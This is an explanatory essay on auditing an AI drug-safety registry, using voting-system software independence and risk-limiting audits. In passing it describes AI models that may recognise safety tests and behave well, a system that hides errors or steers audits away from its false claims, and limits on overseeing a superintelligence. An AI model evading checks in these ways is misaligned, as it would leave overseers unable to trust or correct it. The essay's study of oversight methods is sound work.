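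The main objection to the argument is that AI also makes checking easier. A proof assistant can check a million lines that no person would read, and a rival AI system can direct a doctor to the one file that matters. If AI doubled checkers' productivity every year, they would keep up with output that doubled every year. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI could train people faster, but they call using AI to verify AI a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence. Their model assumes a large penalty for blind spots that the two systems share. Kohli's results are evidence that such a penalty exists, but they don't show that it is as large as the model assumes.

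People can check what a model reports finding much more easily than whether it missed something, as with the AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The shrinking share of checked output matters less when a conclusion would survive a few errors, because spot checks can test it. It is much more worrying when a single mistake could be disastrous.

### Verifying an election without trusting the software

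Election officials faced a similar problem with touch-screen voting machines that stored votes only electronically. A voter could see her choice on the screen but not what the machine saved, and nobody could prove that such complicated software had no faults. If someone later questioned the result, officials could only check it against the records stored by the same machines.

*On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed a standard that avoids the need to trust the software. A voting system is software independent if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in who wins. The journal version (Rivest, 2008) suggests imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all the software. With paperless machines, the adversary could steal an election without being detected. With hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner,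 the adversary could make the scanner report a false total, but a hand count would reveal it.

Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". He rejects several alternatives that resemble current AI checks. Officials can run test votes on a few machines during an election, but malicious software might recognise the test and behave well, as some AI models appear to do in safety evaluations. Officials could also run systems from different vendors side by side, but Rivest thinks this would be hard to arrange and probably wouldn't remove the dependence on software. The measurements of correlated errors suggest a similar worry about AI.

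He also distinguishes strong from weak software independence. In the strong form, officials can correct a wrong result without rerunning the election, for instance by recounting the paper records. In the weak form, they can discover that something went wrong but can't recover the true result.

Paper ballots make a wrong result detectable, but someone still has to examine them. Officials can use a risk-limiting audit to decide how many to check. Stark (2023) defines it as a procedure that never changes a correct outcome and has at most a chosen chance, called the risk limit, of failing to correct a wrong one. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, officials examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the result. If the evidence stays weak, they count every ballot.

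Suppose the scanner produces a record for each of 100,000 ballots, and auditors can find the ballot that matches each record. A standard formula gives the number of ballots they need to compare:

n = (N − (b − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/b)), rounded up

N is the number of ballots, b is the smallest number of wrong records that could change the winner, and c is the chance of finding at least one wrong record. Auditors get the formula by setting the chance of missing all b wrong records, which is about (1 − n/(N − (b − 1)/2))^b, equal to 1 − c.

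If one candidate leads another by 10,000 votes, at least 5,000 records must be wrong to change the result, because moving one vote from the loser to the winner changes the margin by two. For a 95% chance of catching a wrong result, the sample sizes are:

| Reported margin | Wrong records needed to change the winner | Ballots to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 500 | 596 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 5,815 |

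If all 59 ballots match their records, the auditors can stop. In the simplest version of the audit, any mismatch leads to a full hand count, and the risk limit is 5%. With a million ballots and the same 10% margin, the sample would still be 59.

How officials keep their records greatly affects how many ballot cards an audit must examine. In 2022 Georgia audited whole batches of ballots and tabulated more than 231,000 cards. Stark calculates that a method he proposes would have needed about 1,300.

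### Using the same design for the registry

The registry would meet a similar standard if an unnoticed error in the system couldn't change a conclusion about the drug without leaving a way to find out. Hospitals' own records could serve as the paper ballots. The ministry would follow four steps:

1. Hospitals keep their original records where neither the registry system nor its operator can change them.
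2. The system gives the ministry a verdict on each user of the drug, and these verdicts must add up to the total it reports.
3. The ministry then picks patients at random, for example by rolling dice in public.
4. Doctors read those patients' hospital records without seeing the system's verdicts, and the ministry compares the two.

Suppose the system reports that 2% of the half-million users, or 10,000 people, became seriously ill. The ministry would withdraw the drug if the true figure were 3%, or 15,000. The system's conclusion can be wrong only if at least 5,000 ill patients appear in its list as healthy. By the formula, doctors need to read 298 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At five minutes each, this takes about 25 hours.

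Accidental errors complicate this. If the system misclassifies one user in 500 for harmless reasons, a sample of 298 has about a 45% chance of including such a case, and reviewing all half a million records in response would be a huge overreaction. The ministry can decide in advance to tolerate one error, but it must then examine about 470 records to keep the same protection.

A sample drawn from the system's list can't reveal patients who are missing from it. Rivest gives the example of polling stations that record only electronically who has turned up to vote. Nobody can then check that the number of ballots matches the number of voters, even if every ballot is on paper. The ministry should therefore also draw about 300 patients from the hospitals' lists and look for them in the registry. The system couldn't avoid detection by splitting its errors between the two lists. If it hid 2,500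 ill patients in each way, each sample would miss them about 22% of the time, but both would miss them only about 5% of the time.

This design could catch even unintended errors. A doctor who reads a file from the large hospital would recognise liver failure whatever code the hospital used. But a sample of 298 would almost certainly miss a harm as rare as ten liver failures among half a million users.

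The hospitals' records are independent only if the registry system didn't write them. Suppose the system drafts doctors' notes and most doctors approve them without reading. A machine that marks paper ballots raises a similar problem when voters don't look at the printout. Rivest counts such a machine as software independent because he assumes that enough voters will check. If one doctor in 20 reads the notes carefully, about 250 doctors would notice if the system altered 5,000 notes. If it altered only ten notes, the chance that anyone would notice is about 40%.

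Somebody also has to keep the original data. The ministry could save money by storing only a short fingerprint of each hospital's data, but then it could detect a change without being able to restore the original, so the registry would have only the weak form of independence. Marchal and colleagues expect that AI agents may one day reorganise archives and so influence what knowledge people can find. A hospital that let the registry system tidy up its old files could lose its evidence without anyone deciding to destroy it.

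These audits could also help doctors keep their skills. If junior doctors read the 600 or so files without AI and senior doctors reviewed their answers, each audit would give the juniors about 50 hours of practice, or 5,000 hours over a hundred audits a year. The ministry could include files of patients whose diagnosis had been settled by autopsy, to see whether its doctors were getting worse.

### Can people oversee a far more capable system?

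The registry audit needs only doctors who can tell whether a patient was seriously ill. Some writers think human oversight will fail once AI becomes much more capable than people.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in "On monitorability of AI" (2024) that people can't monitor advanced AI well enough to foresee some of its abilities before they appear. His argument depends on abilities being able to emerge without warning signs that people would understand. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that people can't check what a system has already done. The ministry can count ill patients without predicting what the registry system will be able to do next year. Yampolskiy's claim matters most when the first use of a new ability could do irreversible damage.

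*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, published in April 2026, argues more broadly that theories of good government assume that those who govern and those they govern have a roughly similar level of understanding. A parliament can let a central bank set interest rates, for example, because it can judge the bank's performance and take the power back. An AI system with far greater abilities might understand parliament much better than parliament understood the system.

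The paper tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority against six requirements, such as accountability and the ability to shut it down, and finds structural failures in four. According to the paper, better institutions might fix two of these, but the other two need new political theory because citizens couldn't follow the system's reasons or effectively contest its power. The paper also warns that safeguards that are now separate could fail together, since they all depend on people's ability to evaluate the system. A court and a regulator that both rely on an explanation neither can assess would add little to each other's checks.

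This argument holds only if the gap in ability is very large and affects people's ability to judge results as well as reasoning. The paper discusses Joseph Raz's view that people can accept an authority on its record without understanding its reasons, but only while they can still judge that record independently. Judging a record independently doesn't always take comparable intelligence. Election officials, for example, can catch a scanner's mistake by counting paper ballots, and could still do so if the scanner's software were far more intelligent than they are.

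But counting can't settle everything. Suppose the system recommends refusing the drug to everyone over 80 and spending the money on children's hospitals. The ministry could check how many people in each group later died, but it couldn't tell from those figures whether the policy was fair. If nobody could follow the system's reasons, citizens would have to obey a rule that no official could justify to them. The paper's case is strongest for decisions like this one.

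The more optimistic view, that partial checks, rival systems and separate records are enough for many decisions, also depends on demanding premises. The harm has to leave evidence outside the system, and any error that matters has to be large enough for a feasible sample to find. A rival system must have its own data and not share the errors it is supposed to catch. People also have to be able to act on what they find. If the hospitals can no longer treat patients without the registry system, the ministry may prove that the system is wrong and still be unable to switch it off.

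Whether a good track record is enough also depends on whether there is time to respond to a failure. Suppose a system has made 1,000 decisions of some kind and none has gone badly. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a system with that rate would get through 1,000 decisions without a failure about 5% of the time. That rate might be tolerable for many drugs, since the ministry can withdraw a drug when patients start to fall ill, but not for decisions where a single failure could kill millions of people.

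The optimists are probably right about the average illness rate among half a million users, and the pessimists are probably right about irreversible decisions and policies that need a public justification. Drug safety involves both kinds of question. A common side effect is fairly easy to audit and a rare one may be missed, however sophisticated the registry system is.

### When the system chooses the questions

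All of these checks start with a question that a dominant system may have chosen. An audit could confirm every figure in a 30-day study and still miss exhaustion that begins after six months. Software independence doesn't protect against this. Rivest notes that a voting machine could sway voters by showing one candidate's name slightly more brightly. He excludes this from his definition, which covers only whether the result matches the votes people cast.

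The system could also influence which claims the ministry audits. Suppose it makes 1,000 claims a year, ten of them are false, and the ministry can afford 20 audits. Choosing at random gives the ministry about an 18% chance of testing at least one false claim. If the system recommends the 20 "most important" claims instead, and can identify the false ones, it can reduce that chance to zero by leaving them out. Hospitals, patients' groups and rival companies could raise the chance by nominating claims they have their own reasons to doubt.

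A question that nobody has asked is harder to notice. People who learn about drugs mainly from the registry system may never think to ask about exhaustion, and a rival system trained on similar data might not suggest it either. The ministry could get around this by telephoning 2,000 randomly chosen users and 2,000 similar non-users and asking a very general question, such as how they have been feeling. If 200 of the non-users (10%) and 300 of the users (15%) mentioned exhaustion, chance would rarely produce a difference that large. The ministry's staff would have to read the answers themselves, because a summary by the registry system could leave out the exhaustion.
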